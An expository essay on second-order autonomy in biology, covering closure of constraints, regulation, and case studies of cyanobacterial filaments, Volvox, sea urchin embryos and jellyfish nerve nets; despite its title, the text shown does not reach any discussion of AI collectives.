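# Second-order autonomy in multicellular organisms and insect colonies, and what an AI collective would need to have it

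## What second-order autonomy means

Second-order autonomy is a concept in the philosophy of biology. A group of living things has it when the group produces mechanisms that keep it going by regulating its members, which makes the group a living whole in its own right. The cells of an animal are the usual example, and the honey bee colony is a disputed one. The concept is part of autonomy theory, also called the organizational account of life, which explains living systems by how their parts keep one another in existence, more than by genes and evolutionary history.

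A cell maintains itself by taking in food, replacing worn-out proteins and patching its membrane, and it dies if it stops. A bee does the same on a larger scale. Ten thousand cells in a dish, or bees in a box, are ten thousand self-maintaining things. Sometimes the group itself, such as an animal or perhaps a colony, is also self-maintaining. The puzzle behind second-order autonomy is what has to be true of the group for this to happen. Sticking together is not enough, since the bacteria in dental plaque do that. Depending on one another doesn't seem to be enough either. A fig tree and the wasps that pollinate it cannot reproduce without each other, but few people would call them a single organism.

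### Where the idea comes from

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant described an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another and, by doing so, produce the whole. *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) presents the modern literature as translating that idea into scientific terms. The psychologist Jean Piaget described an organism as open to matter and energy but closed in its organization, meaning that its components make each other, and later authors kept this pairing. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis, thinking mainly of the single cell.

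Maturana and Varela then moved up a level. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987) they treated cells as first-order unities, many-celled organisms as second-order unities, and societies, including those of insects, as third-order ones. They left open whether an animal produces itself in the same strict sense as its cells do. (On their count a bee colony is third-order, because a bee is already a group of cells. The "second" in second-order autonomy is better read as relative, meaning one step up from members that are already autonomous.)

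Later authors took up that open question, but they first had to fix the notion of closure. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, argues that the early work was extremely abstract and used closure to explain life and even cognition while hardly explaining closure itself. Alvaro Moreno, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Matteo Mossio tied the idea to thermodynamics. Building and repairing parts requires work, and work requires structures that direct energy, so an organism has to make those structures too. In 2014, Argyris Arnellos, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo applied this revised notion to groups of cells. They argued that such a group is an organism only if mechanisms operating between the cells regulate how those cells divide and specialize, and they gave the sea urchin embryo as an example that meets this condition.

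Other versions of closure developed alongside this one. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of them, starting with the cybernetician Ross Ashby's in 1952, and says that people often confuse closure with feedback loops or self-organization. The account of second-order autonomy is based on the most recent version on the list, closure of constraints.

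### Closure of constraints

The definitions come from Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. A process is any change that alters, consumes or produces something, written A → B. A structure C is a constraint on that process, at a time scale τ, if it meets two conditions:

- At τ, the process under the influence of C differs from the process without it, as far as B is concerned.
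- At τ, the features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It makes a reaction run far faster and comes out of it unchanged. But it is a constraint only on the time scale of the reaction. Over shorter times it changes as it binds and releases the molecules it works on, and over longer times it falls apart.

Because constraints decay, something has to rebuild them. Suppose C₁ is a constraint at scale τ₁, and the process that produces it, A₂ → C₁, runs under another constraint C₂ at scale τ₂. Then C₁ depends on C₂, which can be written C₂ ⇒ C₁. The dependence is direct if C₂ acts on the last step in producing some relevant feature of C₁, with no further step after it. A set of constraints S is closed when three things hold:

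- For every Cᵢ in S there is another member Cⱼ with Cⱼ ⇒ Cᵢ, and this dependence is direct.
- For every Cᵢ in S there is another member Cₖ with Cᵢ ⇒ Cₖ.
- S does not divide into two sets that are each closed.

In words, each constraint in the set exists partly because of another and helps maintain another, and together they form a single system rather than two separate ones.

A simplified cell with two constraints illustrates this. One constraint is the cell's membrane, M. The other is E, an enzyme in the membrane that finishes the fatty molecules the membrane is made of.

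| Process | Constraint on it | What the constraint does | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| precursors → finished membrane molecules | E | speeds up a reaction that would otherwise barely happen | E ⇒ M |
| amino acids → enzyme | M | keeps the ingredients and the protein-building machinery from drifting away | M ⇒ E |

Neither constraint goes into the product it helps to make. The enzyme remains after it finishes a molecule, and the membrane remains after the cell assembles an enzyme. But both wear out over hours or days, and if either disappears for good, the other soon does too, so {E, M} is closed. A real cell has thousands of constraints in the loop, including ribosomes, which build proteins by reading RNA without using it up.

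In the cartoon, the enzyme acts faster than the cell can make it, while the membrane contains the cell's contents for longer than any one repair takes. Montévil and Mossio point out that closure always needs both arrangements. In a simple ring, this is because each constraint produces the next, so the differences between successive time scales must add up to zero around the ring. Unless all the time scales are equal, some differences are positive and others negative.

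The cell still exchanges food, heat and waste with its surroundings. These exchanges happen at the level of processes, while closure is a relation among constraints, which channel the flow without being part of it. The heart also fits this account, although it seems to transfer energy to the blood. That energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which the heartbeat uses up. The heart's architecture constrains the release of the energy and is the same after the beat as before. A closed system also doesn't have to make everything it relies on. The slope of a hillside, for example, constrains a plant's water supply but remains part of the environment, because the plant does nothing to produce it.

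The same distinction rules out processes that are only cycles. In the water cycle, rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, and seawater evaporates into clouds, but clouds and rivers are stages of one flow of water. The sun and the ground direct that flow, but the flow doesn't produce either of them.

### From one closed system to a group

A body has closure, and so does each of its cells. Montévil and Mossio argue that these closures remain distinct because a single cell usually exerts no constraint on the body. One cell's effect on the level of insulin, for example, is negligible, so it fails the first condition for a constraint. The tube shape of a blood vessel, which directs the blood, exists only where many cells join, and it lasts while individual cells come and go. The constraints that maintain the body therefore belong to tissues and organs. The cells' closures are nested inside the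 body's closure but distinct from it, and Montévil and Mossio conjecture that this combination is what makes two levels of organization.

Montévil and Mossio's example of a looser group is a human band in which some members hunt and others cook. Everyone depends on everyone else, but cooking comes after hunting, so the dependence on the hunters is indirect and the band as a whole is not strictly closed. Their only theoretical justification for requiring directness is the thought that highly integrated systems need close control of each part, and they only suppose that most loose associations will turn out to be indirect. They also propose measuring the tendency to closure by degree, by counting the dependencies inside a growing volume of space and looking for places where the count climbs steeply and then levels off. By that measure, a film of bacteria would presumably have a weaker tendency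 to closure than a single bacterium. So far the measure has only a toy illustration, and nobody could yet use it to settle a dispute.

Bromeliads are a harder case for the idea that closure alone separates a group from a crowd. These tropical plants hold rainwater among their leaves. Mosquito larvae and microbes live in the water, and spiders string webs across the leaves and catch the adult mosquitoes. Carcasses and droppings fall into the pool, where microbes break them down, and the plant absorbs the nitrogen. Nei Nunes-Neto, Moreno and Charbel El-Hani argued in 2014 that these creatures constrain one another's living conditions in a closed loop. If they are right, the plant and its inhabitants together have closure but are still not an organism. Bich attributes the difference to regulation, because in principle nothing in the bromeliad system adjusts what its members do.

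### Regulation and dynamic decoupling

Regulation occurs when an additional part of a system controls the system's basic processes in response to changes inside or outside the system. Bich sets four requirements for the regulator. It must act on other constraints, not directly on the flow of matter and energy. The system itself must make it. It must respond differently to different conditions. Its interventions must help maintain the system.

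Bacteria, for example, need the amino acid tryptophan, which they can absorb from their surroundings or make with five enzymes. When tryptophan is plentiful, two tryptophan molecules attach to a repressor protein, which then binds to the DNA in front of the genes for those enzymes and blocks their production. When tryptophan runs short, the repressor detaches from the DNA and the cell starts making the enzymes. The five enzymes are ordinary constraints. The repressor controls whether the cell makes them, and doesn't make tryptophan itself.

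This works only because the repressor is partly independent of what it controls, which researchers call dynamic decoupling. The cell's metabolism produces the repressor, but what the repressor does at a given moment depends on what has attached to it. It can switch back and forth without breaking any step in the production process. Regulators also often work on a different time scale from what they regulate. If metabolism fully determined the repressor's behaviour, the repressor would be just another metabolic step and could not respond to anything.

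A system with closure but no regulation can still withstand small disturbances. If supplies drop, some reactions slow down, others slow in turn, and the network may settle into a new balance. Autonomy theorists disagree about how much a system can withstand this way. Mossio, Maël Montévil and Giuseppe Longo wrote in 2016 of a kind of organizational inertia, by which closure tends to restore itself. On their view, regulation is an extra for emergencies. Bich thinks it is needed all the time, because no cell can do everything it is capable of at once. The bacterium *Synechococcus* both photosynthesizes and fixes nitrogen, but the oxygen from photosynthesis poisons the nitrogen-fixing enzyme, so an internal clock schedules photosynthesis for the day and nitrogen fixation for the night. Bich's view seems more accurate for real cells. The question matters less for groups, since the bromeliad shows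 that closure without regulation can leave a group well short of an organism, whatever is true of the simplest imaginable cell.

### The test

Bich's requirements apply to the parts of an organism. Moved up one level and joined to the demands that Arnellos, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo made of cell groups, they give a test. A group has second-order autonomy if:

1. Its members are autonomous, each producing constraints on which it depends.
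2. The group produces constraints that no member produces alone, and these form a closure that keeps the group going.
3. Some of these constraints regulate the members, changing what they do in response to conditions inside or outside the group.
4. These regulators are dynamically decoupled from the activities they regulate.
5. The regulation helps to maintain the group that produces the regulators.

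The first condition excludes some very close partnerships. Mitochondria, the bodies that supply a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but Bich suggests that they have lost their own closure and become parts of the host. If so, a cell with mitochondria is one autonomous system, not a group of them. The third condition excludes many more cases, including flocks of starlings. A flock turns as one because each bird follows its neighbours. This is self-organization, which produces real order without a separate regulator. Regulation and decoupling also come in degrees, so some groups will meet the conditions only partly.

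### Is closure too easy to satisfy?

The best-known criticism of closure is the philosopher Justin Garson's *Against Organizational Functions* (2017). Garson disputes the claim that a part has a biological function when it helps to maintain the system that maintains it. A laboratory gas leak that knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it keeps itself going, but nobody would say that self-preservation is its function. Panic disorder also sustains itself, because each attack leaves the sufferer more anxious, which makes another attack more likely. On Garson's reading, the theory would have to call an illness functional.

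One answer is that neither panic disorder nor the gas leak is a case of closure. Bich says that the loop in panic disorder runs between events, with each attack bringing on the next, while the structures that make attacks possible come from elsewhere in the body. The gas leak likewise produces neither the pipe nor the gas. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, recalls Mossio and Moreno's illustration of a frictionless billiard table on which the balls keep colliding forever. The motion sustains itself but doesn't produce the balls. I think most readers would agree that this answer works against the examples as Garson gives them.

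Rider's own defence is that the theory is a programme for building models, whereas Garson treats closure as a dictionary definition and looks for things that fit it by accident. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't be general, realistic and precise all at once, and closure of constraints aims for generality. Rider compares it to the Carnot engine, an idealized machine that nobody intended to build but from which engineers learned a great deal about real ones. On this view, odd borderline cases are a normal result of generality, and the theory should be judged by whether it helps researchers. Rider's main example is work by Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and colleagues on breast tissue grown in a three-dimensional culture, where experimenters add or remove constraints one at a time to see what each contributes to the tissue's form.

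This is a reasonable defence of the research programme. It is less help in deciding whether a particular colony is one living thing or many, because a model justified by its usefulness does not settle what the colony is. That decision depends mainly on the distinction between closure and mere cycles, and on regulation.

Adding regulation strengthens the reply. Nothing in the gas leak senses conditions and adjusts the leak to suit them. Panic disorder does involve a regulator, the nervous system, but it is reacting to danger where none exists, so Rider, following Moreno and Mossio, can call the disorder a failure of regulation and not a function. Each requirement can also rule out cases that satisfy the other. A thermostat regulates, but it fails the closure requirement because the house did not make it. The bromeliad and the organisms living in it may have closure, but they have no regulator.

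The objection still has some force, because a company that recruits and trains its staff, and adds or cuts shifts as orders change, comes close to meeting all five conditions. Its dependence on laws and a currency that it did not create doesn't rule it out, since closure never required independence, and a bee colony also depends on flowers. Rider expects this kind of problem and warns that extra conditions only invite further counterexamples.

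### The evolutionary yardstick

Many evolutionary biologists instead call a group an organism when it is a unit of selection, meaning that natural selection acts on it as a whole. This happens, for example, when colonies compete and the better-organized ones leave more descendants. *Beyond society* (2009), by David Queller and Joan Strassmann, offers a version that is easier to apply, in which an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. The parts need not be relatives, or even belong to the same species.

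The two measures often agree, and an animal's body passes both. But they can disagree, because second-order autonomy concerns the mechanisms by which a group maintains itself now, while the evolutionary definitions concern whose reproduction the members' behaviour serves. A clump of genetically identical cells may have almost no internal conflict, because every cell's descendants carry the same genes, and still lack any mechanism that regulates the cells on the group's behalf. It would do well on Queller and Strassmann's scale but fail the autonomy test. Conversely, a group can regulate its members closely while some of them pursue their own reproduction at its expense. A mule is a simpler case, since it maintains itself as well as a horse does but is sterile, so selection cannot act on a lineage of mules.

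Bich objects that explanations from natural selection presuppose organisms that already survive and reproduce. An evolutionary biologist can answer that regulators as elaborate as those of an animal body would not exist without a long history of selection for them. Both points seem right, and they don't conflict, since the first is about what selection needs to get started and the second is about how complex regulators arise.

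Both yardsticks apply to policing, in which members of a group prevent or punish defection by others. On the evolutionary view, policing matters because it lowers conflict. On the autonomy view, it may count as regulation, provided the group produces the policing mechanism and the mechanism responds to what members do. But close kinship can also keep conflict low without any policing, so low conflict alone doesn't show that a group is regulated.

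## Three groups of cells: a bacterial filament, a green alga and a sea urchin embryo

Arnellos, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2013), in *Autonomy as a property that characterizes organisms among other multicellular systems*, applied the idea of second-order autonomy to a chain of bacteria, a ball of algal cells and the embryo of a sea urchin. In each group the cells are genetically identical, stay together and divide the labour between specialized types. Because kinship and cohesion are much the same in all three, comparing them helps show what else might separate an organism from a well-coordinated colony. Arnellos and his colleagues argue that a multicellular organism regulates its own development through signals between cells that govern which cells become what, and that only the sea urchin meets this criterion.

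### Nostoc: how a filament spaces out its specialists

*Nostoc punctiforme* is a cyanobacterium, a bacterium that photosynthesizes as plants do, and its cells form a long filament. When usable nitrogen, such as ammonium, is available, the cells are all of the same type and all photosynthesize. When it runs out, about 8% of them turn into heterocysts, thick-walled cells that convert nitrogen gas from the air into a usable form. The enzyme that does this has to be protected from the oxygen that photosynthesis produces, and *Nostoc* protects it by doing the two jobs in different cells. Some single-celled cyanobacteria do them at different times of day instead.

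The two kinds of cell feed each other. *Anabaena, a multicellular model for cyanobacterial cell biology and biotechnology* (Flores, Luque and López-Igual, 2026) describes how researchers showed this in a close relative of *Nostoc*. They gave filaments radioactive carbon for a few minutes in the light and found it only in the photosynthesizing cells. After three or four hours in the dark, it was abundant in the heterocysts too. Labelled nitrogen travelled the other way. A heterocyst has no working enzyme for fixing carbon dioxide, so it depends on its neighbours for food.

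Heterocysts appear at fairly regular intervals, which result from the interplay of two proteins, HetR and PatS:

1. Nitrogen shortage activates a protein called NtcA in all the cells that are at the right stage of their life cycle.
2. NtcA raises the production of HetR, which pushes a cell towards becoming a heterocyst. HetR also promotes its own production, so a cell with a slight lead pulls further ahead.
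3. HetR makes the cell produce PatS as well. Fragments of PatS diffuse into neighbouring cells, bind to the HetR there and stop it from working.
4. The neighbours go back to ordinary growth. Farther along the filament PatS is too dilute to have this effect, and another cell can become a heterocyst.

*Co-option of an ancestral peptidase controls developmental patterning in multicellular cyanobacteria* (Xu, Scholivet and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a related strain, another protein shields HetR inside the developing heterocyst, which prevents the cell from shutting itself down with the PatS it makes. As the filament grows and the gaps widen, new heterocysts form about midway between the old ones.

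Alan Turing proposed that chemicals which interact and spread at different rates could produce patterns like this one, and *HetL, HetR and PatS form a reaction-diffusion system to control pattern formation* treats the filament as an example. The pattern is self-organized, since it comes from local interactions and no cell contains a plan of it. But the filament itself makes PatS, which changes what its cells do when nitrogen runs short. This looks a good deal like regulation, and a flock of starlings has no comparable substance.

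Arnellos and colleagues accept that the concentration of PatS is a group-level constraint, but they find no others. A cell that PatS suppresses does not send a new signal in response, so the exchange ends after one step. They also argue that the process remains tied to metabolism. Whether a cell can become a heterocyst depends on its stage in the cycle of growth and division, and once it does, it never divides again. The filament's growth also pauses for about 24 hours after working heterocysts form, because genes for growth and division become less active.

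### Volvox: how size fixes a cell's fate

*Volvox carteri* is a green alga that lives in ponds as a transparent sphere. About 2,000 small cells at the surface beat their flagella to move the sphere, and 16 much larger cells, called gonidia, lie just beneath them. Only the gonidia reproduce. The rest of the sphere, up to 99% of its volume, is a jelly-like matrix that holds the cells in place.

A gonidium grows large and then divides about 11 times without growing in between. *Molecular and cellular dynamics of early embryonic cell divisions in Volvox carteri* describes the sequence. Five equal divisions produce 32 cells. Sixteen of these, all in one half of the embryo, then each divide into a large cell and a small one. The large cells split off small ones twice more and stop dividing, while the small cells go through about three more rounds of equal division. By the end, each large cell,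 a future gonidium, has roughly 30 times the volume and three times the diameter of a small cell.

At this point the cells differ only in size. Those less than 8 micrometres across become swimming cells, and the larger ones become gonidia. A large cell becomes a gonidium even when it contains only material that would normally have ended up in swimming cells, so size itself, not some special ingredient, seems to be the cause. A gene called *regA* switches on in the small cells and blocks reproduction. *Volvox and volvocine green algae*, a 2020 primer, calls the link between size and fate "a mystery".

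As far as anyone knows, no signal from other cells is involved in this. *Multicellular agency* (Arnellos and Moreno, 2015) adds that the cells of a grown sphere are not known to communicate directly either. *Volvox* therefore has a sharper division of labour than *Nostoc*, with less communication between its cells.

### The sea urchin: signals that lead to further signals

The purple sea urchin, *Strongylocentrotus purpuratus*, develops from a fertilized egg into a swimming larva with five major tissues in about three days. At 27 to 30 hours, its cells start folding inward to form a gut. By then the cells that will make the skeleton, the gut and the outer layer already have their fates.

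These fates depend heavily on a cell's neighbours. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos apart, and single cells that would each have made half a body grew into small but complete larvae.

Biologists have since traced many of the signals involved. One chain starts at one end of the embryo, with a group of cells that will build the larva's skeleton. These cells have a protein called Delta on their surfaces. Where one of them touches a neighbour, Delta activates a receptor called Notch on the neighbour's surface. This turns on genes that make the neighbour part of the mesoderm, the layer that gives rise to pigment cells and muscle. Cells one row farther out receive no Delta and go on to form gut. The new mesoderm cells then produce Delta themselves, so the cells created by one signal send the next. Stefan Materna and Eric Davidson reported in 2012 that disrupting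 this later round of signalling stopped the embryo from forming its coelomic pouches, the sacs from which much of the adult body grows.

Arnellos and colleagues pick out three properties of the embryo's signals. The signals are varied, and different combinations have different effects. They are recursive, meaning some switch the production of others on or off. They are also dynamically decoupled from the cells' own upkeep, because they work on a different timescale and can vary without disrupting a cell's basic processes.

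### Why division of labour is not enough

All three groups have specialized cells that contribute to the life of the whole, but that isn't enough to make a group autonomous. If it were, all three would count as autonomous, and so would many colonies and companies. The alga is the clearest counterexample, because its cells take up different jobs without the group steering them. Each cell follows its own internal rule, and the geometry of the earlier divisions ensures that the right number of cells end up above and below 8 micrometres in diameter.

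A greater variety of signals lets a cell distinguish more situations. If a cell can detect only whether one signal is present, it can distinguish two situations, which is enough for the two cell types of *Nostoc*. With *k* such signals it could in principle distinguish 2ᵏ situations, or 1,024 for ten signals. Recursion adds to this, because each round of signalling changes which cells send signals in the next. Arnellos and colleagues compare the signals to the enzymes in a cell, because in both cases the system makes the structures that direct its own construction.

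The part of the argument about metabolism is weaker. Human nerve cells don't divide either, and nobody takes this to mean that the human body lacks control over its own development. Nitrogen shortage sets the process off, but that doesn't count against PatS, because the tryptophan repressor in a bacterium also depends on the state of metabolism and is a standard example of a regulator. A regulator's response must be able to vary without breaking the process it controls, and in the filament it can, at least within limits. The stronger argument against *Nostoc* is that its signals don't lead to anything further.

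### Later findings on Nostoc and Volvox

The evidence is against the claim that PatS is the only constraint at the level of the filament. Cells of the heavily studied strain PCC 7120 make at least two other inhibitors of HetR, HetN and PatX. Xu and colleagues found that PatX becomes active after the cell exports it and an enzyme called PatP cuts it, producing a fragment of six amino acids that binds tightly to HetR. Deleting the gene for PatS raised the share of heterocysts from 9% to 12%. When the researchers deleted the gene for PatP as well, the share was 37% after two days.

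Losing PatS, PatX and HetN together is lethal, according to *Inactivation of Three RG(S/T)GR Pentapeptide-Containing Negative Regulators of HetR Results in Lethal Differentiation of Anabaena PCC 7120*. This is probably because too many cells become heterocysts, which neither divide nor fix carbon, leaving too few other cells to feed the filament and make it grow.

These results show that the filament depends on its signals to stay alive, a stronger dependence than the 2013 comparison described. They don't show much more variety in what the signals do, since all three inhibitors act against HetR. None of the three is known to make the receiving cell send a different signal, so the conclusion about recursion doesn't change.

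The evidence on PatX also weakens the claim that the process is tied to nitrogen metabolism. Xu and colleagues report that filamentous cyanobacteria which never form heterocysts have both PatX and HetR, and that the pair appears to be older than heterocysts. One proposal is that the pair originally controlled which cells in a filament die. If so, evolution has attached the same regulator to two different outcomes, as one would expect if the regulator were partly decoupled from both. However, Flores and colleagues note that taxonomists have regarded the group containing PCC 7120 as atypical of *Nostoc*, so the details may differ in *N. punctiforme*.

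The size rule in *Volvox* is more a fact about one species than about division of labour in algae. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* reports that size alone does not determine a cell's fate in every species of *Volvox*. *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* reports that body and reproductive cells are almost the same size in a new colony of *Astrephomene*, a related alga that evolved the two cell types independently. Something other than size at birth presumably separates them, and this may include signals between cells.

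Even *V. carteri* uses a signal at one point in its life. It normally reproduces asexually, but when its pond is drying up it switches to sex, which produces zygotes that can survive harsh conditions. David and Marilyn Kirk found in 1986 that heat-shocked swimming cells produce a protein that makes the gonidia develop sexual offspring. Here one part of the group responds to outside conditions by changing how another part develops. But this is only one signal, and it plays no part in the ordinary split between swimming cells and gonidia, so *Volvox* cells still influence each other's development far less than cells in a sea urchin embryo do.

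### A line or a matter of degree?

Arnellos and colleagues write that the mechanisms between cells in *Nostoc* and *Volvox* are "not sufficiently diverse and recursive", but they don't say how much diversity and recursion would be enough. Recursion alone wouldn't make a filament much like an animal, although it looks like the best candidate for a sharp line, because a signal either leads to further signals or it doesn't. If biologists found that suppressed cells in *Nostoc* sent out a second substance, the filament would be recursive, but it would still have far more in common with the filament as now described than with an animal.

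Three cases can't show where a threshold lies either. Two of them have only two main cell types, and the third is an animal embryo. The comparison leaves out sponges, seaweeds and slime moulds, which might fall in between. In a 2012 conference abstract, *Autonomous Multicellular Organisms and Regulatory Developmental Mechanisms*, Arnellos concedes that autonomy is difficult to use in practice to distinguish parts, groups of parts and wholes.

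Other work from the same school treats individuality as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp line. In *Integrating Multicellular Systems*, Bich (2024) argues that the degree depends on how far control reaches. Short-range control works between neighbouring cells, medium-range control affects whole groups of cells, and long-range control connects distant parts of the body through vessels or nerves. Bacterial films lack long-range control, so Bich calls them individuals in a weaker sense than animals.

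This scale doesn't match the earlier comparison very well. Bich uses the sea urchin's separation of mesoderm from gut as an example of short-range control with effects that spread over a medium range. PatS also acts over several cells, so the early embryo might not rank far above the filament by range alone. The embryo's advantage comes from how many signals it has and how they build on one another. Bich also allows for dimensions other than range, such as the precision of control.

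The five conditions for second-order autonomy also give a graded result:

| Condition | *Nostoc* filament | *Volvox carteri* | Sea urchin embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous members | Yes, though heterocysts need carbon from neighbours | Yes | Yes |
| Constraints that the group produces | Inhibitors spread along the filament | The shared matrix | Many signals between cells |
| Regulation of the members | Yes, by inhibitors with one target | Only in the switch to sex | Yes, by varied and recursive signals |
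| Dynamic decoupling | Partial | Little | Strong |
| Regulation that maintains the group | Yes | Doubtful, since it mainly serves the offspring | Yes |

On this reading, the filament partly passes the test and does better than the alga. The embryo differs greatly from both, so the comparison is still useful when autonomy is treated as a matter of degree. But it is then too simple to call *Nostoc* "not autonomous".

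### The evolutionary yardstick reverses the order

*Volvox* has a stronger claim than *Nostoc* to be a group that natural selection acts on as a whole. Its swimming cells leave no descendants, so their genes reach the next generation only through the gonidia of the same sphere. *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* describes this as a redistribution of fitness, in which the swimming cells specialize in survival and the gonidia in reproduction. In a *Nostoc* filament, however, more than 90% of the cells can still divide, and in its relative *Anabaena* a new filament generally starts when an old one breaks. Biologists also readily call *Volvox* an organism, and *Cell Type-Specific Promoters of Volvox carteri for Molecular Cell Biology Studies* describes it as "basically the simplest type of differentiated multicellular organism".

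Arnellos and colleagues deny that *Volvox* is autonomous, and they also suggest that without overall control of development its cells don't form a unit of selection in their own right. This second claim is hard to accept, because spheres of *Volvox* can differ from one another, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer offspring, which is all that selection among them requires.

A better argument is that the split between body and reproductive cells created nothing very new. Arnellos and Moreno point out that it only separated abilities which the alga's single-celled ancestor already combined. The split may also have limited the alga's further evolution. Its body cells never divide and its gonidia divide only to make a whole new sphere, so there is little opportunity for a third or fourth cell type to evolve. But *Volvox* can still be a whole now, even if its prospects for further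 evolution are poor.

### Is regulating development the same as self-maintenance?

Rama raises a more basic problem in *Autonomy and Development*. Autonomy theory explains what a system does by what keeps the system going, but an embryo keeps changing into something else. At one stage it is a hollow ball of cells, and the need to keep that ball intact doesn't explain why it turns into a larva with a gut. Rama thinks the sea urchin comparison implicitly supports this objection, because it explains development by which signals steer cells towards which fates, not by what the embryo needs to survive at each stage.

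Defenders of autonomy theory can answer that an embryo has to stay alive while it changes, and that signals that coordinate the change help it do so. This shows that development and self-maintenance occur together in an embryo, but not that the need for self-maintenance explains the direction of development, so Rama's point still holds.

The objection is stronger against the claim that regulating development is what makes a group of cells a multicellular organism than against the general test. That test is whether a group regulates what its members do in ways that keep the group going. A group can do this by controlling what its members grow into, which is an especially thorough method in animals, but it could also direct members that are already fully formed.

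## When many cells act as one: swarm, alga, flytrap and jellyfish

Fully formed cells can still act together, most visibly by moving. Arnellos and Moreno ask when such a movement is the group's own action and when it is only the sum of its members' actions. The question hardly arises for a lone bacterium swimming towards food. But each cell in a group may be able to sense and move for itself, so what looks like one action could be thousands of separate ones that happen to fit together.

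### Building a body and acting on the world

Arnellos and Moreno divide a living system's processes into two kinds. Constitutive processes build and maintain the body, through development and metabolism. Interactive processes change the surroundings for the system's benefit, in response to conditions it detects. Chasing prey and releasing a chemical that repels an attacker are both interactive. Digestion and sweating are not, because they don't change the surroundings in a way that helps the system.

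In plants, the two kinds of process are hard to tell apart. A plant in patchy light puts more growth into its better-lit shoots, so it adapts by building its body differently. Animals mostly adapt by moving, which is much faster than growing and is reversible.

The constitutive-interactive closure principle holds that in a system that acts as a whole, each kind of process depends on the other. The body's organization governs its actions, and the actions help to keep that organization going. This resembles closure of constraints, except that the loop runs through the outside world. An action counts as integrated, and not merely coordinated, if it meets two conditions:

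- It comes from the whole system and not only from a part of it.
- Its effects help to produce and maintain the whole body, not just one aspect of it.

### Three movements without a common source

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that hunts in swarms of around 100,000 cells. Each cell pulls itself along with hair-like filaments that catch on the material around its neighbours. The swarm glides one way for almost eight minutes and then reverses. When it reaches a colony of other microbes, rhythmic waves run through the swarm for several days while its cells break open the prey and feed on them.

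Each cell responds to the chemicals around it and, among other cells, only to those it touches, though the hunt looks like a concerted attack. The cells are all alike during the hunt, so none specializes in sensing or steering. The waves are self-organized, like the turns of a starling flock. When food runs out, the cells stop swarming and form a mound that holds spores, and they cannot hunt while maintaining it.

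A *Volvox* sphere swims towards light without even this much contact between its cells, which are not known to signal to one another. Their coordination comes from their positions, which are set during development. Each swimming cell has an eyespot, and the largest and most light-sensitive cells are at the front. The rear is heavier, and all the flagella beat towards it. As each cell adjusts its beating to the light it detects, the sphere moves forward at up to two or three metres an hour. This is more precise than swarming, but the arrangement is fixed for life, so the sphere can't acquire other ways of moving. Arnellos and Moreno conclude that the swimming starts separately in each swimming cell.

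The Venus flytrap is a harder case because it has differentiated tissues and fast electrical signals. When an insect touches a hair inside a trap, an electrical pulse spreads across the leaf and charged particles build up for a short time. A second touch within about 20 seconds pushes the build-up past a threshold. Water then shifts within the leaf and the trap snaps shut in about a tenth of a second, although biologists disagree about the exact mechanism.

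Each trap does this independently, so one can be digesting an insect while another is still open. The plant cannot combine signals from several traps into a joint response. The whole plant benefits from the meal, but only one leaf acts. Arnellos and Moreno trace this to how plants are organized. A plant's body adapts by growing, and the trap is a fast device on an otherwise slow body.

### How a jellyfish makes one stroke

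A jellyfish consists mainly of two sheets of tightly connected cells with jelly between them. Many of these cells can contract, so the sheets are both skin and muscle. Excitation can pass directly from cell to cell, but it then activates everything in its path and cannot skip to a distant target. Nerve cells remove this limitation by forming a nerve net, a mesh of scattered cells that carries signals across the body. Different patterns of activity in the net produce slow swimming, rapid escape or feeding.

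Satterlie (2011), in *Do jellyfish have central nervous systems?*, explains how a nerve net with no fixed direction can drive a single stroke. A signal that starts at one point on the rim runs both ways around the bell. The two waves die out where they meet, because tissue that has just fired cannot immediately fire again. Each muscle contraction lasts long enough that the muscle nearest the starting point is still contracting when the farthest muscle joins in. *Neuronal Synchronization and Bidirectional Activity Spread Explain Efficient Swimming* simulated a whole jellyfish and found that pulses in the net synchronize, which starts the contraction in several sections of the muscle ring in parallel and so shortens the stroke.

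The nerve net can also move one part of the body alone. According to *Phylogenetics of swimming behaviour in Medusozoa*, the net of the small jellyfish *Clytia* works in wedge-shaped zones that run from the rim to the mouth. When a tentacle catches prey, the nearby rim folds inward and brings it to the mouth. A flytrap leaf also moves alone, but the jellyfish's nerve net can combine the movements of its parts into a stroke of the whole bell.

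### Why a separate regulator

The case for a regulator comes largely from the philosopher Wayne Christensen, whom Arnellos and Moreno follow closely. Christensen accepts that members can coordinate by influencing their neighbours, but argues that this works badly once a group has many different things to do. There are two reasons:

- A change has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so the larger the group, the longer it takes to respond.
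- To reach the same overall state every time, the process has to be insensitive to local variation, which leaves few distinct states for the group to reach. If it is sensitive enough to reach many states, it will often end up in the wrong one.

A regulator avoids this trade-off by sensing conditions and sending signals that select one of the available states. Arnellos and Moreno add that the regulator must be decoupled from metabolism. A jellyfish must be able to switch from cruising to fleeing without disrupting the chemistry that keeps its cells alive, much as a bacterium's tryptophan repressor can switch without breaking a step in production. They think only nerve signals can do this in a many-celled body, because a chemical released into the body reaches every cell with the right receptor and interacts directly with metabolism. Electrical activity can target particular cells and circulate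 among the nerve cells with little effect on anything else.

Some animals without nerve cells can still act as a whole body, so the claim about nerves is too strong if it covers every whole-body action. *Bodily Complexity* (Arnellos and Keijzer, 2019) describes two such animals. *Trichoplax*, a small flat sea animal, glides over the seabed on beating hairs (cilia). When it reaches algae, gland cells around its edge release a substance, other secretory cells relay the signal, and the cilia across its whole underside stop beating so that it can feed. A glass sponge stops its feeding current with an electrical signal that spreads through fused cells.

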